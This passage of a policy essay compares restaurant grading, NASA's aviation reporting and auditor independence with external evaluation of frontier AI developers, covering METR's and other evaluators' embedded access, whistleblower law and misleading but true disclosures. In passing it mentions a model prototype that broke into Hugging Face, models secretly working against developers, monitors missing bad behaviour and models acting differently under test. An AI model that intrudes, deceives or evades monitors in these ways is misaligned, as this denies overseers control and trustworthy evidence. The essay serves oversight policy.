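*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used this difference to compare compulsory with voluntary disclosure. Hygiene scores rose by roughly four points where display was compulsory and roughly three where it was voluntary. Restaurants' revenue also became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

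In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with better data and could not reproduce the fall in illness. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before grading began, and neighbouring counties that had not changed their rules showed the same apparent improvement. The rise in scores may also be partly due to lenient scoring, because after grading began many restaurants scored at or just above 90, the minimum for an A. Some inspectors were perhaps reluctant to deny an owner a higher grade over a single point.

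Restaurants' inspection scores rose nearly as much when displaying grade cards was voluntary as when it was compulsory, because officials inspected every restaurant. A customer who saw no card knew that the owner had chosen to hide the grade and took that as a bad sign, as the theory of unraveling predicts. No official inspects every frontier AI model, so customers can't tell whether a silent company has a bad result or none. If the comparison holds, requiring independent tests may achieve more than requiring publication.

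The comparison with restaurant hygiene grades holds only in part. Restaurant inspectors have thermometers and an agreed checklist, but nobody has equivalent tools for assessing loss of control over a model. A careless AI customer may also expose strangers to harm, whereas a diner who ignores a bad grade is the one who falls ill.

### Confidential reports from pilots

Aviation offers the best case for voluntary sharing. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. *The Development of the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Reynard, Billings and colleagues, 1986) describes what followed. The Federal Aviation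 Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

The system works like this:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report of an error or a near miss.
2. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details, and then remove anything that identifies the people involved.
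3. NASA warns the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards and adds the anonymous report to a public database.
4. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it waives the penalty, provided that the reporter wrote to NASA within ten days and the mistake was neither deliberate nor criminal and did not cause an accident.

NASA has received about two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Nobody has measured how many accidents its reporting system has prevented, since there is no comparable country or period without it. NASA warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them.

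A similar body for AI could have collected the early warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. But the promise of leniency persuades pilots to report only because the FAA can punish them. Aviation also has mandatory accident reporting and an independent board to investigate accidents, so voluntary reports supplement a legal duty.

Some of aviation's advantages would be hard to copy in AI. Pilots share their passengers' danger, and an airline can't hide the wreckage of a crash. An airline reveals little to its rivals by reporting a confusing chart, while a company that reports a dangerous capability reveals how advanced its work is. Anonymity would also offer less protection. An airline pilot is hard to identify among many thousands once their name is removed from a report, but with only half a dozen leading AI developers, rivals could often guess which one had written it.

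### Who pays an auditor, and who can do the work

A reporting body like NASA's receives only the reports people decide to write, whereas an auditor who is willing to find unreported problems can look for them.

Payment affects auditors' willingness to report what they find. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These changes made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories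 cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone.

AI companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence, including that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company. Donations fund METR, although AI companies give it free access to their models. If it publishes a harsh report, it could lose that access, but it has no fee to lose. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consultancy with which it has a commercial partnership, so Accenture has more at stake in the relationship than METR does.

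Competent evaluators are scarce. Each of the six companies in the White House accord needs an auditor by 31 December, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Six teams the size of METR's six-person team at Anthropic would total only 36 people, but they would need to understand how a test of a frontier model can go wrong, and the companies they would audit compete to hire people who do. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ziosi and colleagues say California will have to strengthen its supply of evaluators. An ordinary audit firm could confirm that a company followed its own procedures, but it would struggle to judge whether the procedures were any good.

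### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR's staff "employee-like access", and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic reasons that some of the evidence would help criminals or competitors if published, so an outsider should see it and tell the public what it implies.

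The first large test of this idea came three weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to make each model safe. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment. It did most of the work before Anthropic announced the new access.

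METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and said it was removing details "that could accelerate other AI developers".

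METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic gave METR more than it had expected, including test scores for unreleased models, although the company could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to use those models itself. It admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

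The redaction is probably heavy because of the subject, since how fast a company improves its models, and why, is close to what its rivals most want to know. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risk from internal AI agents at four companies and reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

An evaluator can also find errors that are not visible in the published text. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about what the model could do, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to show much. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.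 A regulator who received only the published report would therefore have lacked good evidence for its conclusion.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic by admitting evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** looks for signs that models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and checks whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
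- **Goodfire** examines what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
- **METR** searches OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for bad behaviour that the company's monitors missed.
- **Transluce** reviews the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's embedded assessment pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but considers Altman's promise unmet.

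The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI pilots. It draws on statements by the companies and evaluators. Apollo's publication terms are given as Mowshowitz quotes them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
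| Company's power over the report | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information |
| Main further limit | Company can refuse requests for evidence | Staff conversations need confirmation before Apollo can use them | Nothing published about internal-only models |
| Can it tell readers how the limits affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

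OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable if a report reveals a flaw the company hasn't fixed yet, but a late report is of little use to anyone deciding how to respond to the model.

The rule on internal-only models would matter more. If Transluce found an internal model with the same tendencies as the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, it could not publish the finding. It would give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than silence, but people inside the organisation would still decide whether to tell anyone else.

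The rule on staff conversations could also hide facts that were never written down. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers dismissed a warning. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish the evidence that documents are least likely to contain.

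Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will likewise list what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. These rights don't give the public the missing evidence, but they stop a company from presenting a restricted inspection as a complete one. Neither arrangement is based on a law, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

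### Employees who report their own company

Employees may know about a problem before any auditor asks about it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

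In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left without signing, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it covers illegal acts, and no law yet dealt with many of the risks that worried them. A month later, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had unlawfully discouraged staff from going to regulators.

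OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against people who report problems in good faith. The company also acknowledges that employees may go to government agencies, including California's attorney general, and has run an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. When AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, compared frontier companies' public commitments, it called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive. Anthropic had also published a policy by then, but xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not.

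Some of this has been law in California since January 2026. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who work on risk for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed of how their reports are being handled. The European Union's general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

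California's special protection applies only to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not qualify, and a contractor may not either. Employees who don't qualify can still use California's older law, which protects people who report illegal acts. The disclosure rules make that law more useful because leaving a danger out of a safety framework may now be illegal, so an employee who reports the omission has a stronger claim to protection.

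No public case appears to have relied on SB 53's whistleblower protection so far, but employees may still have used it, because reports to the attorney general or through internal channels can stay confidential. Staff at OpenAI reportedly raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in, but the public heard about them only afterwards. Speaking up can also end a career in a small industry, even when the law forbids dismissal, so officials can't rely on whistleblowers for routine information.

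### True statements that tell readers little

Auditors and whistleblowers are best at exposing lies and omissions. A company can leave its readers uninformed without lying or omitting anything, most simply by running a weak test. A model that fails once in every 200 attempts has a 22% chance of completing 300 test runs without failing, and the company can then truthfully report that it found no failures. If customers use that model a million times a day, it will fail about 5,000 times daily.

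More runs would solve that problem, but they would not fix a badly chosen test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research also warns that models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

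Careful wording can hide a result that the company knows. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the confidential version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. The public statement was true, but readers could not tell from it whether the speedup was close to two or only 1.3. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

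Legal duties can encourage this kind of writing. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a company reason to have lawyers read every draft. Lawyers tend to prefer "we found no evidence that the model can do this" to "we think it probably can't", because the first is easier to defend. But a company can truthfully say it found no evidence whether it searched for six months or an afternoon.

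A regulator can make vague reports harder to write by asking how many hours the testers spent, whether the safeguards were on, which planned tests the company dropped, and what evidence most strongly contradicts its conclusion. METR's review of the staff survey shows why such details matter, because the sample size and the handling of one blank answer changed how strongly the result counted as evidence.

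In the test case, the maker of the flaw-finding model could send California a summary in April saying it had found no evidence that the model could carry out a catastrophic attack without human oversight. The summary would be true even if engineers had spent only two days on the question and the model had meanwhile helped them find dozens of serious flaws. An evaluator with employee-like access could read the engineers' records and ask why the summary left the flaws out. A member of the risk team could go to the attorney general. But an accurate summary may not have broken any rule, so SB 53 would protect that person only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.
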